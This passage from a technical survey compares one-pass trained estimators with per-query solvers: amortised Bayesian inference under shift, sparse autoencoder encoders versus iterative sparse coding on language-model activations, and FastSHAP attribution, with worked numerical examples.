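The transport term is the difference in average excess loss between training and deployment. If a network's excess loss is 0.01 nats on 90% of training tables and 0.20 nats on the other 10%, the average is 0.029 nats. If the harder tables make up half of the cases in deployment, the average rises to 0.105 nats, even though the network and the correct answers have not changed. The transport term is then 0.076 nats.

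A pure frequency shift therefore acts only through transport. New cases lower $\lambda$ and bring in the off-support term, and they add coverage error if the rules behind them are also new. A changed question harms these networks less than most fixed predictors, because the labelled rows in the context show the new rule. If the generator could have produced that rule, the network can adapt to it in a single pass.

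### Small gaps on average, larger ones in rare cases

Nobody can compute the exact answer for the generators behind current networks, so Hülskamp and colleagues built a simpler generator, in which a small random neural network assigns the labels. For each table they computed a reference answer with 24 MCMC chains, each with 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps. On average, the fixed network performed almost as well as the reference for contexts of 4 to 4,096 rows.

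The remaining error was concentrated in a few inputs, mostly near the boundary between the two classes. The worst 10% of inputs accounted for 60–66% of the total divergence from the reference with 64 rows of context, and over 80% with 1,024 rows or more. An average calibration check would not have revealed this, because both the network and the reference had calibration slopes within 0.03 of the ideal value of 1 for contexts of 64 rows or more.

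The gap also depended on how common large tables had been in training. One network trained on tables whose row counts were spread evenly, and another on a mix with fewer large tables. With 4,096 rows of context, the first network's divergence from the reference was 5.5 times that of a single MCMC chain, and the second network's was 11 times. In a separate test, Hülskamp and colleagues multiplied all the features by 1.5, 2 or 3 without changing the labelling rule. This is a frequency shift, because the inputs become less typical but the method for finding the exact answer stays the same. The gap between network and reference grew with the multiplier at every context size from 64 rows upwards.

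The MCMC reference also has errors. When predicting numbers instead of classes, the network did better than MCMC at the largest context sizes on tables with little noise, because the pooled chains gave predictions that were too spread out. A sampler's advantage depends on how well it has converged, and no sampler is guaranteed to converge within a fixed number of steps.

### Shared and removable error

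Without a reference, developers can still measure part of the amortisation error by training several networks independently and comparing them. Let $q_1, \dots, q_K$ be the networks' predictions, $\bar q$ their average, and $A$ the amortisation error. Then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A(q_k) = A(\bar q) + \text{gain from averaging}.$$

The error of the averaged prediction, $A(\bar q)$, is the part that all the networks share. The gain from averaging is never negative and is zero only if the networks agree.

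Suppose the exact probability of "harmful" is 0.8 and two networks predict 0.6 and 0.9. Their average error is 0.068 nats. Averaging their predictions gives 0.75, which has an error of only 0.007 nats, so averaging removes 0.061 nats. If both networks had predicted 0.6, each would have had an error of 0.092 nats, and averaging would not have reduced it. Disagreement between networks can therefore reveal some errors without labels, but networks can also agree on a wrong answer.

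The networks still disagreed after more training. As the number of training tables grew, the error due to limited training data fell 30- to 50-fold, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of tables, but disagreement between networks levelled off after about 10,000 tables. After that, the share of cases for which two networks predicted different classes fell only from 9.1% to 7.6% for one architecture and from 6.7% to 3.7% for another. Increasing the network from 1.5 to 9 million parameters reduced disagreement on real data from 7.5% to 5.9%. Hülskamp and colleagues suggest that the remaining disagreement comes from cases so rare in training that they hardly affect the objective.

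Averaging independently trained networks improved the log predictive score by 1.7–3.1% for small models on contexts within the training range. Averaging eight full-size models improved it by 0.8% on 170 real classification datasets, but took eight times as much compute per prediction. The full-size models also disagreed more on unfamiliar data. The median divergence between their predictions was 0.0011 nats on datasets within the generator's range, and 0.0043 nats on datasets that were outside it or had test rows from later periods or different groups. On real data, however, disagreement reflects both incomplete training and the shift, so a developer can't use it to tell which one to fix.

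### Samplers and trained estimators under a wrong model

The exact answer under the assumed model has been the standard so far, but it can be wrong when the model is wrong. Samplers and trained estimators then go wrong in different ways. In *BayesFlow 2*, a paper on a software library for amortised Bayesian inference, Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026) point out that a converged MCMC sampler still returns the posterior of the assumed model, however poorly that model describes reality. A trained estimator can drift away from that posterior when it receives data unlike its simulations. Its output then reflects its training data and architecture, and may not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update.

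*Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (Mishra, Habermann and colleagues, 2025) tests an estimator on the instrument example with $s^2 = 1$, in ten dimensions. The exact posterior variance is 1/2 in each dimension, whatever the reading. An estimator trained on 1,024 simulated readings centred on zero did well near zero, but its variance fell almost to zero for readings around 2 or higher, so it was unjustifiably most certain where it had the least training data.

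A sampler would have returned the correct variance, but only because the model was right about the noise. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews what exact inference gives when the model is wrong. If $g$ is the true distribution of the data and no parameter value reproduces it, the posterior settles as data accumulate on

$$\theta_{\mathrm{KL}} = \arg\min_\theta \mathrm{KL}\big(g \,\|\, p(\cdot\,; \theta)\big),$$

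the parameter whose predictions are closest to the truth. This is a well-defined answer, though a few outliers can shift it a long way. The stated uncertainty is less reliable. Suppose that a model assumes readings with a variance of 1 when the true variance is 4. After 100 readings and with a flat prior, the posterior for the mean has a standard deviation of 0.1, but the average of 100 such readings really varies with a standard deviation of 0.2. A nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true mean only about 67% of the time. With 10,000 readings both figures are ten times smaller, and the interval still has 67% coverage.

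Per-query inference is protected from a shift in inputs only while its objective is still correct. A frequency shift doesn't affect a solver, because the formula for each case stays the same. Nor does a new case, if the formula describes it correctly. If the problem itself changes, the solver keeps solving the old one until somebody updates the formula, which is usually much quicker than retraining a predictor. For a reasoning judge, the written policy takes the place of the formula.

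### Training on unlabelled cases

If developers have real data from the new setting but no correct answers for it, they can use the model's own formula to train the estimator there. Bayes's rule implies that

$$p(x) = \frac{p(x \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(\theta \mid x)}$$

has the same value for every $\theta$, since $p(x)$ doesn't depend on $\theta$. If the estimator's answer $q(\theta \mid x)$ replaces the true posterior and is wrong, the ratio varies with $\theta$. The self-consistency loss is the variance of its logarithm over values of $\theta$ drawn from $q$. For a reading of 2 from the better instrument, the old encoder's answer gives a log ratio of $4\theta - \theta^2$ plus a constant, which differs by 3 nats between $\theta = 0$ and $\theta = 1$. With the correct posterior, the log ratio is the same everywhere.

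When the likelihood is known, only the exact posterior brings this loss to zero. A constant ratio means that $q$ is proportional to $p(x \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)$, and since $q$ integrates to one, it must equal the posterior. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the loss can be added to ordinary training on simulations without changing the target, wherever the unlabelled data come from. The loss corrects the estimator's extrapolation errors, but it doesn't correct a wrong model.

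In the Gaussian test, adding 32 unlabelled readings centred on 3 made the estimator match the exact posterior almost perfectly, even for readings far beyond 3. As few as four gave a clear improvement. But the unlabelled readings had to differ from the simulations, and those centred on zero didn't bring the same benefit.

A second test used air passenger numbers from 15 European countries, with a long MCMC run as the reference. Averaged over all 15 countries, the distance from the reference posterior for one coefficient was 0.161 without the new loss, 0.054 when the loss used unlabelled data from eight countries, and 0.009 when it used data from all 15. For the noise parameter, the distances were 0.304, 0.170 and 0.011. The lowest distances came from training on data from every country tested, so they are weaker evidence about unseen cases.

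Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency*, found the same pattern when they used estimators to judge which of several models best explains a dataset. After training with unlabelled data centred on 5, the results were almost exact for test data centred on 5, but a small error remained for test data centred on 8. In a psychology experiment with 17 participants, the estimates nearly matched a slow reference method when the training included data from all 17. When it included data from only ten, the estimates were less accurate for the other seven. Networks that predicted the evidence for a model or its probability without first estimating its parameters failed on shifted data with or without the new loss.

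The method is also much weaker when the likelihood is unknown and a second network has to estimate it. The two networks can then be consistent but both wrong. For example, the ratio is constant if one network always returns the prior and the other gives every value of $\theta$ the same likelihood. Kucharský and colleagues found inconsistent benefits in this situation. The method therefore works best for models that a sampler could also handle, where its advantage is speed.

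When the data shift repeatedly, adapting an estimator to each new dataset can ruin its answers on earlier ones. Mishra, Kucharský and Bürkner (2026) found this in *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, and two remedies reduced the forgetting in their three case studies. One keeps a small store of past observations and includes them in each update, and the other penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier datasets.

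### Changing the target

Other methods deliberately target something other than the posterior of the assumed model. Jewson describes one that raises the likelihood to a power below 1, so that the data count for less. In the example with the wrong variance, a power of 1/4 would give intervals of the right width. *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* (2026) objects that this weakens good and corrupted observations equally. It instead seeks to replace the likelihood with a loss that limits the effect of corrupted data while keeping inference amortised.

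Domain adaptation changes the target less directly. Many estimators first compress the data into a short summary. Domain adaptation adds a penalty for differences between the summaries of simulated data and those of unlabelled real data, which pushes the network to ignore whatever distinguishes the two. Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues (2025), in *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?*, tested two versions. One reduces a statistical distance between the two sets of summaries, and the other trains the network to make them harder for a classifier to tell apart.

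In the larger experiment, networks learned to restore blurred images of handwritten digits and then had to restore images that differed from the training set in one of four ways. The table gives the normalised error (lower is better), with ranges covering three strengths of the penalty.

| Change in the real data | No adaptation | Statistical distance | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits from another collection | 0.252 | 0.312–0.393 | 0.342–0.373 |
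| Stronger blur | 0.169 | 0.134–0.325 | 0.109–0.135 |
| Random black and white pixels | 0.326 | 0.253–0.324 | 0.207–0.252 |
| Two rows blacked out | 0.326 | 0.175–0.324 | 0.173–0.223 |

Adaptation with a classifier helped whenever the camera had changed or the image was damaged, because the network could learn to ignore the disturbance. Both versions did harm when the digits themselves came from another collection, because the penalty trained the network to ignore the differences between simulated and real data that it needed to correct its prior.

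Too strong a penalty also destroyed useful information. At the highest setting, the statistical-distance method made the summaries of real and simulated data indistinguishable, but the summaries no longer contained any information about the image, so the error was about 0.32 for all three kinds of blur and damage.

In a simpler Gaussian experiment, Elsemüller and colleagues replaced some observations with corrupted values. Both versions of domain adaptation then had much lower errors than the exact posterior, which was computed as if the corrupted values were real evidence. When they changed the noise level instead, the classifier version did badly on the new data, but its results on simulated data still looked good, so tests on simulations alone would not have revealed the failure.

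One recommended check is to simulate new data from the estimator's outputs and compare them with the real observations. This needs no labels and can help decide which cases to send to a slower sampler. In the image experiment, the comparison followed the true error closely. In the Gaussian experiment, it reliably detected failures caused by a wrong prior but hardly responded to a wrong noise level or to corrupted observations.

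## Sparse autoencoder encoders and iterative sparse coding

Researchers can compare an SAE's one-pass encoder with an iterative solver on the same dictionary to investigate how much of the SAE's error comes from the encoder and how much from the dictionary.

### Superposition and the sparse coding objective

In the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, each token has an activation vector of 2,304 numbers. Such a vector may carry information about far more than 2,304 concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model gives each concept its own direction $w_j$ and adds together the directions of the concepts that are present:

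$$y \approx h_1 w_1 + h_2 w_2 + \dots + h_N w_N = Wh.$$

Here $h_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, and the dictionary $W$ has the directions as its columns. A space with $M$ dimensions has room for only $M$ mutually perpendicular directions, so if $N$ is larger than $M$, some of them overlap. When every direction has length 1, measuring $y$ along $w_i$ gives

$$w_i^\top y = h_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i^\top w_j)\, h_j.$$

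The sum is interference from other features. A feature that is absent can still get a high reading because the features that are present point partly in the same direction.

There are also more unknown strengths than equations, so infinitely many vectors $h$ produce the same $y$. Sparse coding chooses among them by assuming that only a few features are active. Finding the smallest set of features is intractable in general, so the sparse coding objective introduced earlier, $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y - Wh \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$, penalises the sum of their strengths instead. This objective is convex, so a solver can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. If few enough features are active and their directions are different enough, compressed sensing theory guarantees that the true strengths can be recovered. In an example from Barin-Pacela and colleagues with a million concepts, 100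 of them active at once, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and a purely linear readout needs about 20,000, leaving out constant factors.

### One multiplication and a threshold

A small example shows how the methods differ. It has three directions in a plane, $w_1 = (1, 0)$, $w_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $w_3 = (0.8, -0.6)$, and only one feature is active at a time, with a strength between 0 and 1.

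A basic SAE encoder computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e y + b)$, where the ReLU function replaces negative values with zero. Each feature therefore has its own weight vector $v$ and threshold $t$, and it fires when $v^\top y > t$. If the detector for feature one must never fire falsely, then $v^\top w_2$ and $v^\top w_3$ can be at most $t$. But $w_2 + w_3 = 1.6\,w_1$, so

$$1.6\, v^\top w_1 \le 2t, \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad v^\top w_1 \le 1.25\,t.$$

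When feature one is active with strength $s$, the reading is $s\,v^\top w_1$, which can exceed $t$ only if $s$ is above 0.8. More training can't improve on this limit, which the weights $v = (1, 0)$ with $t = 0.8$ already reach. With these weights, lowering $t$ to 0.5 would cause false alarms whenever feature two or three was stronger than 0.625.

A TopK SAE, which keeps only the $k$ highest readings, gets every case right with $k = 1$ if it uses the dictionary as its encoder. Like the basic encoder, it works in a single pass, but it compares the features with one another instead of treating each one separately.

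### Repeated gradient and shrinkage steps

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) starts from $h = 0$ and repeats

$$h^{(t+1)} = S_{\eta\lambda}\!\left(h^{(t)} + \eta\, W^\top (y - W h^{(t)})\right).$$

The residual $y - Wh^{(t)}$ is the part of the activation that the current features don't explain. The gradient step, of size $\eta$, strengthens features that point along the residual. The shrinkage function $S_{\eta\lambda}$ then moves every value towards zero by $\eta\lambda$, and sets any value that would cross zero to zero. The first iteration is a matrix multiplication followed by a threshold, like an SAE encoder.

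Suppose feature one is active with strength 0.5, so $y = (0.5, 0)$, and let $\eta = 0.4$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. After one step, $h = (0.16, 0.12, 0.12)$, so all three features are active. As feature one explains more of the activation, less evidence remains for the other two, and they reach zero at step 39. Feature one settles at 0.4 instead of 0.5 because the penalty shrinks every active feature. ISTA detects feature one at any strength above 0.1, and a smaller $\lambda$ would lower that limit.

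FISTA, the fast version, adds momentum by starting each step from a point slightly beyond the current estimate, in the direction of the last change. Its error after $t$ steps falls in proportion to $1/t^2$, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues give 100 to 300 steps as typical. LISTA, or learned ISTA, is a compromise that trains the matrices and thresholds of 10 to 20 ISTA steps to reach a similar solution. Training LISTA requires many activation vectors paired with their sparse codes, whereas an SAE learns from the vectors alone (*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, 2026).

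### Matching pursuit

Matching pursuit chooses features one at a time. It finds the feature whose direction has the largest dot product with the residual, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats. In the example, if only feature two is active, with strength $s$, the three dot products are $0.8s$, $s$ and $0.28s$. The algorithm picks feature two, assigns it strength $s$, and leaves a residual of zero. It recovers every one-feature case exactly, however weak the feature.

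Two overlapping features are harder, because matching pursuit never revises a strength once it has set it. Orthogonal matching pursuit corrects this by refitting all the chosen strengths together after each choice. If feature one has strength 1 and feature two has strength 0.5, the activation is $(1.4, 0.3)$, and the methods give these answers:

| Method | Feature one | Feature two | Feature three |
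|---|---|---|---|
| True strengths | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| TopK, $k = 2$, with the dictionary as encoder | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit, two steps | 1.4 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit, two steps | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| ISTA or FISTA, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0 |

All four methods find the right features here, but TopK and plain matching pursuit count the overlap towards feature one. TopK also counts it towards feature two.

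### Why a one-pass encoder must sometimes fail

In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt prove that the problem is general. Their theorem covers $N$ features in an activation space of $M$ dimensions, with $N > M$, where any combination of up to $K \geq 2$ features can occur. An encoder made of one linear map and a fixed nonlinearity can't recover every combination, even if $M is large enough and the feature directions are different enough for a solver to do so.

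The proof assumes a perfect ReLU encoder and derives a contradiction. It uses $N$ activation vectors, each containing a single feature. For the vector containing only feature $i$, the encoder's value for feature $i$ just before the ReLU must equal the feature's strength, and its values for all other features must be zero or negative.

The sum of the vectors for features $i$ and $j$ is also a valid input because $K$ is at least 2, and the correct strength of feature $i$ is unchanged. The encoder is linear before the ReLU, so its value for feature $i$ is now the old value plus the contribution from the vector for $j$, which must therefore be exactly zero. The same argument applies to every pair, so the $N \times N$ table of values is zero everywhere except on the diagonal, and its rank is $N$. But each row is a linear function of a vector with only $M$ dimensions, so the rank can't exceed $M$.

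The condition on $K$ is necessary. With three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane and one feature active at a time, the active feature produces negative readings for the other two, so a ReLU encoder recovers every case. The earlier example fails with only one active feature because its first direction lies between the other two.

The theorem's standard is exact recovery of every allowed combination, so it doesn't establish how large the gap is. O'Neill and colleagues note that it is compatible with earlier proofs that a ReLU encoder close to the true dictionary finds the right features in most randomly drawn cases. The theorem doesn't apply to encoders with several layers or repeated steps.

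Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, prove a related result for noisy data. If a feature's direction partly overlaps with another's, no function of a single weighted sum of the activation can give the exact probability that the feature is present. Most of the common SAE types compute each feature from a single weighted sum, though TopK does not.

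They explain the result with the example of a wet lawn, which rain or a sprinkler could have caused. If the roof is also wet, rain is more likely and the sprinkler is therefore less likely, although the roof is no direct evidence about the sprinkler. Statisticians call this "explaining away". How much one piece of evidence should count depends on the other evidence, which a fixed weighted sum can't take into account. ISTA takes it into account because active features reduce the residual that supports competing features.

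### O'Neill and colleagues' experiments

O'Neill and colleagues then measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 features active at a time. They compared an SAE, a larger trained encoder with a hidden layer (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), full sparse coding, and a solver that used the SAE's dictionary. To score each method, they paired each true feature with a learned one and averaged the correlations between their strengths. A score of 1 on this measure, the mean correlation coefficient, means perfect recovery.

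Given the true dictionary, the MLP scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE, and the solver, starting from the SAE's answer, scored highest. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, the solver with the SAE's dictionary did about as well as the SAE. Sparse coding, which learned its own dictionary, did over 10% better. The benefit of a solver therefore depended heavily on the dictionary it used.

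In a larger test with 1,000 features, where the encoders trained on the correct codes, the MLP's lead over the SAE was slightly bigger. When some features were much more common than others, sparse coding still did best with an unknown dictionary, but by a smaller margin.

O'Neill and colleagues trained three methods on activations from GPT-2 Small, each with a dictionary of 16,896 features. They took 500 features from each method. For each feature, GPT-4o wrote an explanation based on the examples that activated it most. A second copy then used the explanation to predict which new examples would activate the feature.

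The median score for these predictions was about 0.6 for both the SAE and iterative sparse coding, and 0.83 for the MLP. Per-query inference therefore did not improve on the SAE here, but a larger amortised encoder did. The MLP also had the lowest reconstruction error (0.055, compared with 0.061 for the SAE and 0.070 for sparse coding).

The comparison may be unfair to sparse coding, because O'Neill and colleagues had not tuned it for this scale and thought poor training probably explained its low score. They could not explain why the MLP outscored the SAE. Each method also learned its own dictionary, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the encoder.

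### New combinations of familiar features

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested what happens when familiar features appear in new combinations. In their simplest version, the training data pair feature one with feature two and feature two with feature three, but never one with three. In the larger versions, feature one appears only with partners from the first half of the feature list during training, and only with partners from the second half during the test. A classifier must decide from the inferred features whether feature one's strength is above 0.5. During training it could succeed by tracking feature one's usual partners, but that fails on the new combinations.

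To test whether the problem is solvable, they ran FISTA with the true dictionary, which they call the oracle. It classified about 97% of the new combinations correctly at every size from 50 to 10,000 features. Its correlation score is given as at least 0.95 in the scaling section, which covers familiar combinations, and at least 0.83 in the conclusion, which covers new ones. On either figure, the activations contain the information needed to solve the problem.

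They also gave one SAE in the three-feature version a larger encoder, with an extra layer of 256 units. It recovered the combinations in its training data almost perfectly, but it mapped every new combination to one of those. O'Neill and colleagues' larger encoder had also worked well, but they tested it only on data like its training data.

More data didn't help the SAEs either. With 100 features, sparse coding with a dictionary learned from scratch scored about 0.5 with 100 training examples and 0.98 with 1,000. ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off at around 0.35 to 0.45 with as many as 100,000 examples, and JumpReLU SAEs got worse.

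Learning the dictionary became much harder as the number of features grew. With 10,000 features, sparse coding scored only about 0.3, although it did almost as well on new combinations as on familiar ones. With up to 500 features, it classified new combinations more accurately than a linear probe on the raw activations (0.92 against 0.83), but it was less accurate than the probe with more than 500. The paper's conclusion gives this limit as 1,000 features instead of 500.

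### Replacing the encoder

To test whether the encoder was the main problem, Barin-Pacela and colleagues froze each SAE's dictionary and ran the FISTA solver on it, starting either from zero or from the SAE's own answer. In the main comparison, the SAEs and both FISTA versions scored between about 0.15 and 0.4, while sparse coding with its own dictionary scored between 0.75 and 0.95. The exception was TopK, which at small sizes reached about 0.87 on new combinations without a solver.

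Most of this result is due to the dictionaries. With 5,000 features, the learned directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones, where 1 means identical. Correcting the lengths of the directions made no difference. No solver can find a feature whose direction is missing from the dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary limits performance more than the encoder does.

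Some details in the paper suggest a larger role for the encoder. In one appendix, replacing the encoder consistently improved on the SAEs, especially for new combinations. In another, choosing a better $\lambda$ for the solver raised the score from 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs with 5,000 features, which was still far below the oracle. According to the text, the accuracy of TopK's dictionary disappears at large sizes, but a caption gives a cosine similarity above 0.9 at every size. If the caption is right, the dictionary can hardly be what limits TopK with 5,000 features, where its encoder selected almost entirely wrong features.

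Replacing the encoder after training also can't show how much harm the original encoder did during training. An SAE learns its dictionary from the features that its encoder selects, so poor inference can lead to a poor dictionary, which a better solver can't repair after training. Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe the bottleneck as the amortisation of dictionary learning.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* found larger benefits from replacing the encoder, but on a different measure, recovery of the language model's original performance. With the dictionaries frozen, orthogonal matching pursuit scored 0.003 to 0.118 higher than the trained encoder on a scale where 1 means full performance, with the largest gains for the most heavily compressed dictionaries. This shows that orthogonal matching pursuit rebuilt activations more faithfully, which it can do even if the dictionary's directions don't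 match the model's real features.

### Learning the dictionary with a solver

The alternative is to use iterative inference from the start of training. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) did this by building matching pursuit into the encoder and training the dictionary through its steps. *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (Chanin, 2025) applied the method to Gemma-2-2B with a dictionary of about 32,000 features. According to Vafaii and colleagues' review of this work, the method reconstructed activations better than one-pass SAEs, but its features were worse for detecting concepts and training took much longer. Chanin advised against it as a first choice for practical interpretability.

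*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) uses matching pursuit to build a dictionary from real activation vectors, adding those that the existing dictionary reconstructs worst. Training takes about 1% of the time and data an SAE needs, which made it possible to analyse a model with 405 billion parameters on one consumer graphics card. The dictionaries usually perform somewhat worse than SAEs.

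Vafaii and colleagues report better results with BeFOND, a method with no trained encoder. It gives every feature a probability of being active and refines the probabilities over about ten steps, during which overlapping features suppress one another. BeFOND also adjusts its dictionary updates so that it can learn rare features as fast as common ones. In ordinary gradient descent, a feature active in one case in 10,000 gets updates 100 times smaller, on average, than one active in one case in 100.

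They tested it on Gemma-2-2B with dictionaries of up to 524,288 features. One benchmark measures how well a classifier can detect a concept from a single feature, and another how well researchers can change one attribute in the model without disturbing others. At the largest size, the scores were:

| Method | Training tokens | Single-feature detection | Selective change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.789 | 0.827 |
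| Best one-pass SAE trained on the same budget | 50 million | 0.774 | 0.748 |
| Google's published SAE | 8 billion | 0.774 | 0.756 |
| Another iterative method | 50 million | 0.751 | 0.685 |

The best one-pass SAE was a different type on each benchmark. The iterative method in the last row did worse than the one-pass SAEs, so iterative inference alone wasn't enough to improve results. BeFOND's lead on the detection benchmark was smaller when the classifier could use five features. BeFOND needs little training data but still takes a lot of compute to train, because every example requires repeated inference steps and more compute-intensive dictionary updates.

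### Better one-pass encoders and better objectives

Other researchers have kept the single pass and changed what the encoder can express. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) lets one feature take both positive and negative values, so "pressure too high" and "pressure too low" could share a direction, whereas a standard SAE would need two features.

In six tests on two language models, their SAE reconstructed activations about as well as a standard one with twice as many features. At the same sparsity, the share of features that never fired was 35 to 82 percentage points lower. In a blinded review, the two sides of a feature rarely had opposite meanings that a person could name, so using fewer features doesn't necessarily make them easier to understand.

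Mencattini and colleagues designed an encoder for image models that uses neighbouring patches. It estimates the part of each patch's features that its neighbours share, then infers the rest for each patch separately. They also changed the training objective to reward agreement between neighbours. On synthetic data, the encoder recovered the true features better than standard SAEs in 288 of 300 settings, but on a real image model its reconstructions lost some fine detail.

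The standard objective has another weakness. *C²R* (2026) proves, for a case with two features, that the usual sparsity penalties favour splitting a concept across several features or absorbing it into a more specific one.

Suppose a model represents a dog as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "animal" and one for the traits specific to dogs. Using both features gives a penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$. A single "dog" feature along the diagonal reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The solution with the lower penalty leaves the "animal" feature off for dogs, and better optimisation makes that outcome more certain.

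Training can also produce different dictionaries from one run to the next. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) shows theoretically that this is likely for standard SAEs, and proposes a TopK variant that is more stable and reconstructs activations better. With a standard SAE, even exact inference gives an answer that depends on the training run.

### Plain probes on the same activations

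If researchers already know which concept they want to detect, they can train a linear probe directly on the activations, without a dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared the two approaches on eight text classification datasets, covering topics such as occupations, product reviews and programming languages. For each dataset, they trained the same kind of classifier on raw activations, on SAE features, and on features from sparse coding with FISTA. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

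| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21 | 95.62 |
| SAE features | 92.21 | 94.63 |
| Sparse coding features | 92.38 | 95.79 |

On Pythia-70M, a very small language model, SAE features only matched the raw activations, in line with an earlier result by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025). On Gemma, SAE features did worse than raw activations on average. The paper states that SAE features never beat raw activations, but in its results they did slightly better on one of the eight Gemma datasets, a collection of news articles.

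Sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight Gemma datasets and beat the raw activations on six of them. Its average lead over the raw activations was only 0.17 percentage points on each model, with three training runs per method.

These tests used held-out text of the same kind as the training text. No public natural-language benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts from training, so the evidence that sparse coding does better on new combinations comes entirely from the synthetic experiments. The real-model results show that per-query inference is practical with a dictionary of 16,384 features, and that its features are at least as useful as the encoder's for familiar text.

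A probe's accuracy also doesn't show whether a dictionary contains a separate feature for the concept. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) studied a model trained on particle physics data. A linear probe predicted errors in a particle's reconstructed direction with a score of 0.925, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but no single SAE feature passed the study's validation tests for the same task. The probe learned from labels and could use the whole activation vector, whereas the SAE had no labels and had to isolate the concept in one feature. Unlike a probe, an SAE can still find concepts that nobody thought to label.

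## Trained explainers and case-by-case attribution

An SAE encoder predicts which features are active in a model. Other trained tools predict explanations, such as which parts of an input raised a classifier's score, or what a language model's activations reveal about its plans. For some of these explanations, a slower procedure can compute the exact answer for each case, so researchers can measure the prediction's error, but for others there is no known right answer to compare against.

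### Sharing a score among the inputs

Suppose a classifier gives a request a misuse score of 42 out of 100. The request asks for a port scan (A), wants the scan to go unnoticed (B), and names the company's own test server as the target (C). To find out how much each part contributed, an engineer hides some parts and runs the classifier on the rest:

| Visible parts | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
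|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 30 | 12 | 0 | 90 | 12 | 6 | 42 |

The effect of a part depends on what else is visible. Part A adds 30 points on its own but 78 when B is already there. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, is a weighted average of these effects. If $N$ is the set of all $d$ parts and $v(S)$ is the score when only the parts in $S$ are visible, the value of part $i$ is

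$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before $i$. For part A, this gives

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{3}(30) + \tfrac{1}{6}(78) + \tfrac{1}{6}(12) + \tfrac{1}{3}(36) = 37.$$

Part B gets 25 and part C gets −20. The three values add up to 42, the difference between the full score and the score with everything hidden.

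A fourth part would double the number of runs from 8 to 16, because each of the eight combinations could occur with or without it. Twenty parts would need about a million runs, and an image divided into 196 patches about $10^{59}$.

The usual per-query solution is sampling. The engineer draws a random order, reveals the parts one at a time, and records how much each one changes the score. In the order B, A, C, part A adds 78 points, and in the order C, A, B it adds 12. Its average over all six orders is exactly 37, so estimates from random orders are right on average but noisy. Their standard deviation is 20 points with one order and 2 points when averaging 100. KernelSHAP, a popular alternative, draws random subsets and fits values whose sums best match the scores.

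### Predicting the values in one pass

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, trained a network $\phi_\theta$ to predict all the values for an input $x$ in a single pass. The training loss is KernelSHAP's objective averaged over many inputs:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,S}\Big[\big(v_x(S) - v_x(\varnothing) - \textstyle\sum_{i \in S}\phi_{\theta,i}(x)\big)^2\Big].$$

The explainer can be trained without examples whose Shapley values have already been computed. If the outputs have the correct sum, a flexible enough network trained on enough data has its lowest loss when it outputs the exact Shapley values.

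One way to guarantee the correct sum is to spread any error in it equally over the parts. If the network predicts 40, 28 and −20 for the request above, the sum is 48 instead of 42, so the correction subtracts 2 from each. The squared error falls from 18 to 6. Jethani and colleagues prove that this step brings the estimates closer to the exact values unless the sum was already right.

On three tabular datasets, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 runs of the classifier per case to match FastSHAP's accuracy, and the best sampling method needed 200 to 500. With more runs than that, sampling becomes more accurate than FastSHAP's network, whose answer stays the same. Explaining 1,000 images took FastSHAP 0.04 minutes, whereas KernelSHAP took 454 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 1,090 on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs. Training FastSHAP took 694 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 146 on Imagenette.

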